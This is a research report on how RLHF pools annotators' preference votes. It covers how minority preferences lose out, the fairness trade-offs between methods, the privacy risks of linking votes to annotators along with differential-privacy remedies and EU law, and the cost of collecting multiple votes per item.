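Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. This model improved the separation of disputed from agreed pairs by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to find disputed pairs without annotator IDs. They also found that AI judges, which many developers use to compare models, tend to pick a clear winner on disputed prompts. These judges can mark a model down for asking what the user meant, or for refusing a request that some people consider unsafe, so a developer's model may score worse if it is trained not to take sides.

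### Experiments with simulated minorities

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to a minority's preferences as its share of the data shrinks. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes, then trained models on the pooled votes of 60 such annotators, varying the ratio between the groups. The accuracy columns show how often the reward model predicted each group's choices. The win rates show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained language model to the original one, Tulu2-7B.

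| Majority : minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min training | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the damage happens as the ratio of majority to minority annotators rises from 1:1 to 2:1. When the minority makes up a third of the annotators, the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. The model's accuracy rises by only 6 percentage points for the majority and falls by almost 22 for the minority.

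The last row shows the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose. Max-min training uses IDs to group annotators by their votes, with a reward model for each group. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favor:

maximize the smallest value of (average reward of group g − β · penalty) over all groups g

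With this method, the minority's win rate was 60.0%. The majority's was 57.5%, only 0.3 points below its best result with pooled training. In two more experiments with other pairs of groups, the majority's win rate was also about one point or less below its best pooled result.

Each of these win rates comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points, and a real loss for the majority could easily go unnoticed. The max-min models also appear to have been trained on groups of equal size, in which case the fair comparison is with pooled training at a 1:1 ratio. By that comparison, the second group gained 8 points in this experiment and 2 to 3 points in the other two.

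A smaller experiment with GPT-2 illustrates how a model can help a minority with little loss to the majority. The researchers simulated an 80% majority that wanted positive film reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones. Pooled training produced long positive reviews, while max-min training produced short positive ones. Neither group cared about the other's criterion, so one model could satisfy both. This would have been impossible if the minority had wanted negative reviews.

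In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities. When the minority's share fell below about 20%, max-min training no longer served it nearly as well as the majority, because the minority's reward model had too few votes to learn from. Knowing which annotators belong to a minority is therefore not enough to serve it well if there are very few of them. The paper proposes learning shared features from everyone's votes and only a few weights from each group's own votes. In tests with simulated groups, this raised the win rate by up to 20% over max-min training.

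Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 annotators in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. A pooled reward model predicted the best-served group's choices 15.9 percentage points more accurately than the worst-served group's, and separate reward models reduced this gap to 9.6 points. But the pooled model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, worse than guessing, so the results may reflect a poor reward model more than the effects of pooling. The researchers also call two of the groups minorities, although all three were the same size.

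### Experiments with real groups

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used real survey answers from five countries, with dataset sizes of 572 for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Its method resembles max-min training but doesn't use separate reward models. It gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups whose preferences the language model predicts badly, and uses the weights in the next training step.

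With Gemma-2B, this improved the results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The two countries that did worst at first were apparently Egypt and Japan, if the researchers numbered the groups in the order they list them. Japan had the most data, so a lack of data can't explain its poor result. The starting model was already worse at predicting both countries' answers. Giving small groups more weight would not have fixed this, and the researchers' simulations show the same for equally large groups with different preferences.

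However, the experiment leaves out two of the harder problems. The prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one. The researchers also treated each country's most popular option on a question as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. This keeps one country's preferences from overriding another's, but it removes minority preferences within each country before training begins.

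*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the behavior of models trained on ratings from different groups of real people. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings.

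GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046 on the same measure. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083, so the choice of group had a small effect on toxicity relative to training itself, but a substantial one on emotional awareness.

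Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservative participants had rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did. Black and conservative participants may therefore have a different standard, and GPT-4o-mini's may be closer to that of White and liberal participants, so the results don't establish that Black or conservative participants trained worse models. The researchers didn't ask participants which model they found more emotionally aware. They also didn't vary a minority's share of a pooled dataset, so the experiment shows that it matters who the annotators are, but not how much a minority loses from pooling.

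Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they trained on all ratings, by 0.229 on the average rating, by 0.158 on the majority rating, and by 0.146 on one randomly chosen rating. It fell by 0.039 when they used only responses on which all raters agreed. They conclude that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives and weaken training.

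The difference comes partly from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses, and raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so the consensus method had few to use. The amount of data doesn't explain why averaging did much better than random selection, since both use one label per response. Averaging may have helped by reducing noise, which it would do even if no group had distinctive views. The two best methods used every rating but no annotator IDs, so a developer can get this benefit from votes that aren't linked to annotators.

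### Four causes of the same loss

A minority can lose influence at several stages. If 30% of a chatbot's users want B but only 10% of its annotators do, the minority has lost two thirds of its influence before any preferences are collected. Screening annotators can have the same effect. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI tended to reject applicants for its InstructGPT project who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

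Even if the annotators mirror the users, majority voting can still underrepresent the minority's preferences. With three random annotators per pair, B wins the majority label only 22% of the time, and with five, only 16%. Training on every vote avoids this, but pooled training still gives each answer one score, based on how often it wins, not how strongly people feel. If the model must give all users the same answer, even a developer who knew everyone's rewards exactly would have to choose whose preferences to follow.

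Annotator IDs let a developer check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted and how well a reward model predicts those people's choices. To find out whether a group is underrepresented among the annotators, the developer would also need to know how common its preferences are among users. IDs alone fix none of these problems, because they don't change who the annotators are, how votes are counted or the fact that one answer can't suit everybody.

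The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues shows how easily a developer who looks only at overall accuracy can miss this kind of failure. The reward model's accuracy for the minority was 70.4% after training on equally large groups, but 42.0% when the majority supplied ten times as much training data. The researchers tested the model on equal numbers of choices from both groups. If the test set had instead had the same 10:1 ratio as the training data, overall accuracy would have been 68.9%, almost the same as the 68.6% they measured after training on equally large groups.

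### The average or the worst-off group?

Developers who can measure the loss still have to decide how much of it to accept. Suppose 70% of people give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while the other 30% do the reverse. Ignoring the penalty, a developer could choose among these policies:

| Goal | How often the model gives A | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
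| Highest average reward | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Match the votes | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Help the worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Adapt to each user | Depends on the user | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Adapting to each user is best if the developer can do it and the answer affects nobody else. Otherwise, any gain for the minority leaves the majority worse off. Max-min training would produce B half of the time even if only 1% of people wanted it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on the worst-served group can be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they offer a version that lets developers balance that group's performance against the average.

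Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to max-min training in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They require a training goal to rank answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits people's votes. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the rewards meet this requirement, which rules out max-min training.

We can't tell from votes where a person's reward scale begins. Suppose group 1 gives answers X and Y rewards of 3 and 1, and group 2 gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so max-min training chooses Y. If we add 5 points to both of group 2's rewards, everyone votes as before, but the lowest reward is now 3 for X and 1 for Y, so it chooses X. If the groups are equally large, X has the higher average reward in both cases.

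Advocates of max-min training appeal to the principle from social choice theory that society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. The theorem is compatible with that principle but shows that votes alone can't identify who is worst off, so a developer has to add a basis for comparing groups, such as a common zero point. One option is to measure how much each group gains over the starting model. That choice is also a value judgment, because a group that the starting model already served well would look badly off if it gained little.

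Ramesh and colleagues do not need a zero point for the scores because they compare how badly the model predicts each group's choices, a measure that depends only on differences between scores. But if a group's members vote at random, no model can predict their choices well, so the method may keep giving weight to a group that has no preferences to satisfy.

Weighted averages can also favor a minority, since the theorem allows unequal weights. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights and say anything else requires strong justification. In the example with A and B, though, changing the weights doesn't produce a compromise. Without the penalty, the model gives only A until each minority member counts more than 7/3 times as much as a majority member, and then only B.

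### When should a minority view count?

Coyne argues that the right way to combine votes depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely state. Annotators may be extensions of the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, in which case their choices count because of who they are.

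If annotators are extensions of the designers, a dissenting vote is a mistake unless the designers agree with it, and screening by agreement makes sense. Coyne thinks this approach suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because a company has some right to decide how its product talks. A minority that prefers another tone may be worth serving for commercial reasons but has no strong moral claim.

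If annotators provide evidence about facts, a minority can be right. Safety experts sometimes judged that the outvoted raters in DICES were. Some people are better placed than others to see how a text could do harm, so including many kinds of people matters more than including each group in proportion to its size. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the split itself is the evidence, and reducing a 70/30 vote to one label discards that evidence.

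Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for failing to take minority preferences into account when doing so is ethically important. This can happen when developers want to know what the public thinks but use methods suited to extending their own judgment, such as removing outliers or treating dissent as noise. Coyne therefore recommends collecting and combining judgments separately for different qualities, but leaves open how to weigh those qualities when they conflict.

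Safety is difficult because a single rule often has to apply to everyone. An answer may harm people other than the user, so adapting to each user's preferences doesn't solve the problem. Matching the split in annotators' votes would be worse, because if 30% of them wanted a chatbot to help with a dangerous request, it would help 30% of the time. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a shared standard of safety can matter more than individual preferences.

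A single rule doesn't have to be the majority's rule. If 30% of annotators object that an answer demeans them, their votes may be evidence of a harm that the other 70% missed, and a developer should find out why they object before deciding by majority vote. But if the same share want a dangerous answer, their number is a poor reason to provide it. A rule that blocked every answer anyone objected to would go too far, since the strictest annotator could then make the model refuse many harmless requests.

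Evidence can't settle some questions, and others are so contested that people want a say in how a chatbot handles them. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne thinks such decisions call for annotators with authority, which requires a representative sample and a developer who agrees to respect the result. Contractors a company chose for their speed or their agreement with its staff don't have that authority.

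Majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, and Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can win others. Without annotator IDs, a developer can't tell whether different annotators lose on different questions in the training data or the same minority loses every time.

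## Does removing identities protect annotators?

Annotator IDs let a developer see who is repeatedly outvoted, but they also let anyone else who obtains the data see what those people think. Removing the IDs stops most outsiders from building such profiles. It does little to prevent votes from exposing annotators in other ways, and the strongest technical protection works only if somebody limits or counts each person's votes.

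### What linked votes reveal

People's judgments about a text can reveal as much about them as their answers to a questionnaire. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) points out that labeling hate speech may reveal a person's politics, and labeling emotions may reveal their mood or personality. It rates the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for factual labeling, medium for subjective labeling and for evaluating text, and high for writing text. Choosing between two AI answers is a form of evaluation, so it falls in the medium-risk category, but the annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM also wrote the prompts, which puts them in the high-risk category.

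Linking an annotator's votes is useful because together they reveal more about the person than a single vote does, but this also makes it a privacy risk. Suppose that people on the left choose a certain kind of answer to political prompts 60% of the time and people on the right choose it 40% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, a guess at someone's politics is right 60% of the time when based on one vote and about 92% of the time when based on 50 linked votes. Prompts about sex, illness or money allow similar guesses. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers whose judgments of AI-written recommendations reveal their own strategies and appetite for risk.

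Demographic details can reveal who an anonymous annotator is. Orlikowski and colleagues used a sample of toxicity ratings from 5,002 annotators, only 23 of whom identified as non-binary. The dataset has eight levels of education, so there are on average about three non-binary annotators per level. Adding an age bracket would single out many of them. An acquaintance who knows that one of these people does annotation work could then read all of that person's ratings.

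Many annotators are also in a weak position to refuse personal questions. Shmueli and colleagues note that a large share of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, live in developing countries such as India and Bangladesh, and that researchers can't easily verify that workers are adults. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which the median worker on that platform earned about $2 an hour and 94% of crowdworkers had done work that a client rejected or did not pay for. Someone who depends on this income may feel unable to skip a question about religion or sexual orientation. Fleisig and colleagues add that in a country that persecutes a group, members of that group may be unable to identify themselves and annotate safely. Collecting identities could therefore drive away some of the people whose views are hardest to find in the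 data.

### The Mechanical Turk case

Mechanical Turk gives every worker a fixed ID of 14 letters and digits, which clients receive with the finished work. According to Shmueli and colleagues, Lease and colleagues reported in 2013 that Amazon used the same ID for the worker's account elsewhere on its sites. Anyone who searched Google for the ID could find public pages, such as the worker's product reviews, that could reveal who the worker was. Researchers who believed that their crowdworkers were anonymous had no reason to hide the IDs. In 2015, another research team still included its workers' IDs in a published figure that ranked the workers.

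The leak came from reusing an identifier, so using a random code instead would have prevented it. Shmueli and colleagues accept such codes if nobody can map them back to the originals. A code computed from the worker ID by a standard scrambling function does not qualify, because anyone with a list of worker IDs could apply the same function to them and compare the results.

### Finding a person by their votes

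A random code does not protect a person from someone who already knows a few of their judgments from another source. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied film ratings that Netflix had published under random IDs. Eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong. The researchers also matched two subscribers to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

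Preference votes are harder to trace to a person in one respect, since annotators don't normally post their choices in public. But knowing which items a person judged can be enough to identify them. MultiPref has 227 annotators and four votes per pair. If the pairs had been assigned at random, and a colleague knew of two that someone had judged, the chance that at least one other annotator had also judged both would be about 4%. If no one else had, the colleague could read the person's other votes, more than 180 on average. A colleague could plausibly know of two such pairs, because crowdworkers discuss tasks with each other on forums.

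PluriHarms is safer against this attack because every annotator rated every prompt. Knowing which prompts someone saw therefore does not help an attacker, who would need to know some of the scores. The dataset's detailed psychological and demographic profiles are the greater risk.

Pooling blocks both attacks. A colleague who looks up two known pairs in an unlinked version of MultiPref finds four anonymous votes on each and can't link any of them to votes on other pairs. Removing the IDs therefore prevents profiling by people who download a dataset.

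### What pooling leaves exposed

Even without an ID, a vote can be traced to the person who cast it if the prompt identifies them. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and wants to know about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the description. Anyone who recognizes the engineer also learns which answer they preferred, because the vote is stored with the prompt. If the engineer mentions the illness in another conversation, a reader can link the two conversations without an ID.

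Pooling a published dataset also doesn't hide annotators from the companies they work for. Amazon can link a Mechanical Turk ID to a name, an email address and a bank account. Clients can select workers by political affiliation, financial situation and marital status, and the platform automatically shows clients how long each task took. A worker may have more to fear from a client or a platform than from a stranger who has the published data. Díaz and colleagues cite reports that Amazon suspended workers' accounts after the workers criticized the company.

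Removing every link between annotators and their votes can take away one protection, the ability to withdraw their data later. Díaz and colleagues recommend that dataset makers document whether annotators have this option. A developer who has destroyed the record of who cast each vote can't offer it, because nobody can tell which votes to delete.

Finally, the trained model may leak information that the dataset concealed. Cho and Sun point to attacks that extract training examples from a finished model or test whether a particular record was in the training data, and deleting an ID column does not protect against either.

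### Limiting what one person can change

Differential privacy addresses leaks from the finished model. Its user-level version requires that the model would come out almost the same if all of one person's votes were different. More precisely, take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's votes, and any set O of possible trained models. Then

P(training on D gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in O) + δ

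The privacy budget is ε. With ε = 1, one person's votes can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. With ε = 3 the factor is 20, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, so budgets that look similar offer very different protection.

Randomized response is the simplest way to spend a budget on votes. Before anyone records a vote, a random process either keeps it or flips it. For a single vote, the probability of keeping it is

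e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, a vote is kept 73% of the time and flipped otherwise, so anyone who sees it knows it may have been flipped at random. The developer knows the flipping rate and can correct for it on average, but needs more data. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) show in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that if each vote is kept with probability α, n noisy votes are worth about as much as (2α − 1)² · n clean ones. At 73%, a noisy vote is worth about 0.21 of a clean one.

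Randomized response protects someone who votes once, but it protects less well against someone linking many votes by the same person. If an annotator votes 100 times and always picks the answer that favors one political party, about 73 of the noisy votes will still favor it, compared with about 50 by chance. Protecting all of a person's votes together requires dividing the privacy budget ε among them, so each vote of someone with *m* votes is kept with probability e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m)). The table uses ε = 1.

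| Votes per person | Chance that each vote stays truthful | Value of all the person's votes together, in clean votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.025 |
| 100 | 50.25% | 0.0025 |

The values in the last column fall as each person contributes more votes. With this method, a developer would learn roughly 85 times as much by keeping only one vote from each person as by using all 100.

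In either case, someone has to know how many votes each person cast. A developer who receives a pooled dataset can't divide the budget correctly, because ten votes might come from ten people or from one. If the platform caps each person's votes during collection, the developer can pool them without losing this protection. Otherwise, the developer has to keep each person's votes linked internally, even if the published dataset has no IDs.

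Without annotator identities, the public HH-RLHF files don't show how many records each person contributed, which makes it hard to tell how well a privacy method protects each annotator. Cho and Sun tested their method on this dataset, adding noise only while training the reward model. Their guarantee covers the whole record, including the prompt, but applies to each record separately. It can weaken in proportion to the number of records a person contributed. A few prolific workers produced most of Anthropic's early preference data, so some people probably contributed thousands of records.

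### Averaging each person's votes first

Zhang and colleagues designed a method that makes better use of people who vote often. Training normally calculates a gradient for each vote, which is a list of numbers describing how to adjust the model so that it predicts the vote better. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of people and average the gradients of each person's votes, so that everyone contributes one gradient.
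2. Check that most of these personal gradients lie within a distance τ of each other, and stop training if they don't.
3. Remove people whose gradient is far from most of the others.
4. Average the remaining gradients, add random noise in proportion to τ, and adjust the model.

An older method, user-wise DP-SGD, limits every personal gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds noise in proportion to that length. The new method can add less noise because an average over many votes varies less than a single vote. If everyone's votes follow the same preferences, the personal gradients move closer together as the number of votes per person, m, grows, and the distance τ can shrink in proportion to 1/√m.

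Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on film reviews and TL;DR summaries. In the summary test, 1,800 users contributed 50 votes each, and GPT-4 judged how often the model's summaries beat those it wrote before preference training. With ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so training on the votes had made the model worse. With ε = 8, the new algorithm's win rate for Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% to 63%, but this setting lets one person's votes make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely.

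The reduction in noise also depends on the privacy budget, ε. With 50 votes per person and ε = 8, the new algorithm added about a quarter as much noise as user-wise DP-SGD (0.189 against 0.750). With ε = 1, where the privacy guarantee is strong, the two added nearly the same amount (2.429 and 2.402).

The guarantee also covers only the votes. Zhang and colleagues treat prompts and answers as public. This is reasonable when a developer supplies the prompts, but it would leave the engineer with Parkinson's unprotected. Combining their approach with Cho and Sun's would protect every record a person contributed, including the text, but would presumably require more noise than either method uses now.

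### Does the noise fall hardest on small groups?

A developer can publish how many people in each group prefer answer A and protect annotators by adding random noise to each count. With one vote per person, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people achieves differential privacy at ε = 1. In a group of 1,000, this noise typically shifts the result by about 0.14 percentage points, which is negligible. In a group of 10, it shifts the result by about 14 points, nearly as much as the group's sampling error.

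Something similar happens in training, where the noise that hides any one person's votes can also hide those of a small group. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that private training reduced accuracy more for groups with little data. For example, it widened the accuracy gap between White and Black faces in a model that classified faces by gender. Those experiments did not use preference votes, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of data.

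The algorithm by Zhang and colleagues could also harm minorities by removing people whose gradients are far from most of the others. Suppose 90 people in a batch of 100 share one preference and 10 share another, with gradients close together within each group and far apart between the groups. The algorithm removes all 10 dissenters, because it always removes anyone who has fewer than half of the batch nearby. If there are 20 dissenters, the batch fails the check in step 2 and training will usually stop. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their theory assumes that everyone votes according to the same scores, so outliers arise only by chance.

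Their experiment probably couldn't have revealed the problem either. Every user contributed exactly the same number of votes, which suggests that the researchers created the users by dividing up existing comparisons. Such users would differ only by chance. Real annotators with lasting differences would not converge as they vote more, so the algorithm would have to add more noise, exclude the dissenters or stop. A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to could run the algorithm separately for each group, but smaller batches need more noise, so the smallest groups would again get the worst model.

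### Options between full release and pooling

Developers can reduce the risk from linked data without giving up every link. The measures in the table can be combined.

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains exposed | What analysts lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new random ID in each dataset | Connecting a person's votes across datasets or to a platform account | The person's votes within one dataset | Comparisons across datasets |
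| A new random ID after every 50 votes | Long profiles | Short profiles | Much of the ability to find subgroups |
| Broad demographic categories | Singling out people with rare combinations of traits | The votes, if they carry an ID | Results for small groups |
| A few survey answers instead of full demographics | Most identification through traits | People with unusual answers | Some accuracy, and checks on representation |
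| Access for approved researchers only | Searches by strangers | Misuse or leaks by those researchers | Easy replication |
| Deleting the list that connects IDs to names after a set date | Later leaks of the names | The profiles themselves | Later withdrawals and follow-up questions |

Changing each annotator's ID every 50 votes may be the most underrated of these measures. Two linked votes per person are enough to estimate how much people differ. Someone who casts 500 votes would appear as ten people with short histories, so an analyst would overestimate the number of annotators, and therefore the precision of any result, unless the developer disclosed how the IDs worked. The measure also wouldn't protect annotators if each short history came with the same detailed profile, since anyone could use the profile to link the histories.

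Merging the 23 non-binary annotators into a broad category like "other" protects them, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether a model works badly for them.

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether a few questions could replace a long demographic questionnaire. They started with no information about the annotator and added the most useful answer at each step. This led them to three questions, on race, social media use and opinion on toxic posts. The answers predicted individual ratings as well as full demographics did, and gave about half of the improvement that came from using all the demographic and survey answers.

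The reduced version improves privacy on average, but some annotators probably remain easy to single out. Hardly any two annotators had given the same full set of answers, whereas each possible combination in the reduced version matched 31 people on average. The standard deviation was 142, however, so group sizes varied widely, and some combinations probably matched only one or two people. A developer should check the smallest groups instead of the average, and merge or withhold them.

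One of the three questions is about race, so the test doesn't show that developers can do without demographics. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that questions about online habits can provide partial information about traits such as age without confirming anyone's group, but they warn that such stand-ins may introduce their own skews. The questions also suited a dataset about toxic comments, and predicting who prefers short answers would probably require different ones.

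Controlled access has already worked for this dataset. Fleisig's and Orlikowski's teams both thank Deepak Kumar, who led its creation, for giving them access to the data. Orlikowski and colleagues could therefore study individual annotators without the public being able to do the same. Díaz and colleagues recommend that dataset makers state whether they will track or limit how others use the data, and whether they told annotators how they would share it.

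### Pseudonymous votes under EU law

European data protection law applies to personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A vote marked with a pseudonym such as "k7" may qualify, depending partly on who holds it. The leading case, EDPS v SRB, involved a bank, but its facts are close to those of an annotation project.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to the names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

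The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarizes the ruling, which has three parts that matter for annotators:

- Personal opinions relate to their authors by nature, so a regulator doesn't have to analyze their content, purpose or effects to establish this.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
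- The duty to inform people depends on what the organization that collects the data can identify at the time of collection. The SRB had to tell people about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* calls this regulation very closely modeled on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law that covers companies. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls the court's position a relative approach because the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

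A vote that expresses a taste or a moral judgment is probably personal data for a platform or developer that can connect it to a worker, even if the published copy omits the IDs. The data may not be personal for an outside laboratory that receives only random codes and votes on standard prompts. That is much harder to argue if the laboratory also receives detailed profiles or prompts that the annotators wrote. A public release is also harder to defend than a transfer to one laboratory, because colleagues and acquaintances may recognize an annotator. Regardless of what the recipient can see, a company that plans to share the votes should tell annotators about the plan when it collects the votes.

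The law may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have amended the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The EU's data protection authorities objected, partly because of the implications for coded data. In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version adds wording on pseudonymization and on when a person counts as identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

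The European Parliament had not agreed on its own position by then, and negotiations can't begin until it does. On November 19, a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). For now, the existing definition and the 2025 ruling apply.

The main US research ethics rules cover government-funded studies, and most universities apply them to all research on people, but the rules don't cover work inside companies. Shmueli and colleagues argue that a platform's worker ID counts as identifiable private information under these rules, so a university project that obtains one needs at least an initial ethics review. Of the 703 papers using crowdworkers that they found at leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned such a review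 or an exemption.

Workers sometimes need their data to stay linked to them. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, cites a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. An annotator who wants to contest a rejected task or an accusation of careless work needs a record of which votes were theirs.

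## What does keeping the link cost, and can other signals replace it?

Linked data involve several expenses that a developer can accept or refuse separately, and the link itself is the cheapest. Apart from privacy, the usual argument against linked data is that they cost too much, but people who make this argument lump these expenses together.

### Where the money goes

Storing a random annotator ID with each vote takes almost no space or effort. At eight bytes per vote, IDs for the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF would take up 1.3 megabytes, and whoever pays the annotators already has a record of who cast each vote. The main drawback is the privacy risk.

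Having several people label the same item multiplies the cost of labeling it. MultiPref collected four votes on each of 10,461 pairs, enough to label almost 42,000 pairs once. A developer can limit the expense by collecting multiple votes on only a sample of items. In 2019, OpenAI sent 5% of its queries to five labelers each, which took only 20% more votes than labeling every query once.

Asking one person twice adds one vote per repeated item. It also means bringing people back days later, and some won't return.

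Recruiting enough people from small groups can cost far more. If a group makes up 2% of a platform's workers and a developer wants 100 of its members, hiring at random would take about 5,000 people. Targeted recruitment is cheaper, but every additional trait multiplies the number of people needed. DIVE had 637 raters for 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Splitting each combination by three levels of education would take about 1,900 raters to keep the groups the same size. A developer that wants to hear from these groups has to pay for recruitment whether or not it records IDs.

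If each group's reward model learns only from that group's votes, training all of them takes about as much computation as training one model on all the votes. Developers need more computing resources when every reward model has to score every answer, as in max-min training, or when they serve different language models to different users. Developers who use annotator IDs only to check a pooled model avoid both.

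### More items or more votes per item?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one rating on each of many items or many ratings on each of a few. Studies of this choice seem to contradict each other. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of *n* documents gave more stable results than two ratings on each of *n*/2. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison between two AI models more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items.

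Much of the conflict probably comes from what each study wanted to measure. Suppose a developer wants an average over all items, such as a model's mean score. Let *a* be the variance between items and *e* the variance between votes on the same item. With N items, K votes on each and a total budget of B = N · K votes, the variance of the average is

a/N + e/(N · K) = (K · a + e)/B

The variance is smallest at K = 1, because a vote on a new item gives information about both a new item and a new person. If *a* and *e* are equal, buying two votes per item instead of one raises the variance by half. More votes per item are useful when the developer wants to know how people split on each item, which a single vote can't show.

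*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of goal in simulations fitted to real datasets. System A's answers had the same distribution as the human raters' answers. System B's distribution was 70% the raters' and 30% random noise, so a good test should find that A is better. The table shows the smallest total number of votes at which a significance test did so for each of three datasets, with the best number of votes per item in parentheses.

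| Dataset | Comparing majority labels | Comparing full distributions of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| D3 | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |

Extra votes per item can even hurt when the developer compares majority labels. In one simulation with 2,500 votes in total, A scored higher than B in 86% of runs with one vote per item, in 56% with 25 and in 23% with 250. With many votes per item, B's most common answer is usually the same as A's, so taking the majority hides B's noise. With 250 votes per item, there are also only ten items, and ties become frequent. When the researchers compared full distributions instead, A scored higher in 87% of runs at 250 votes per item.

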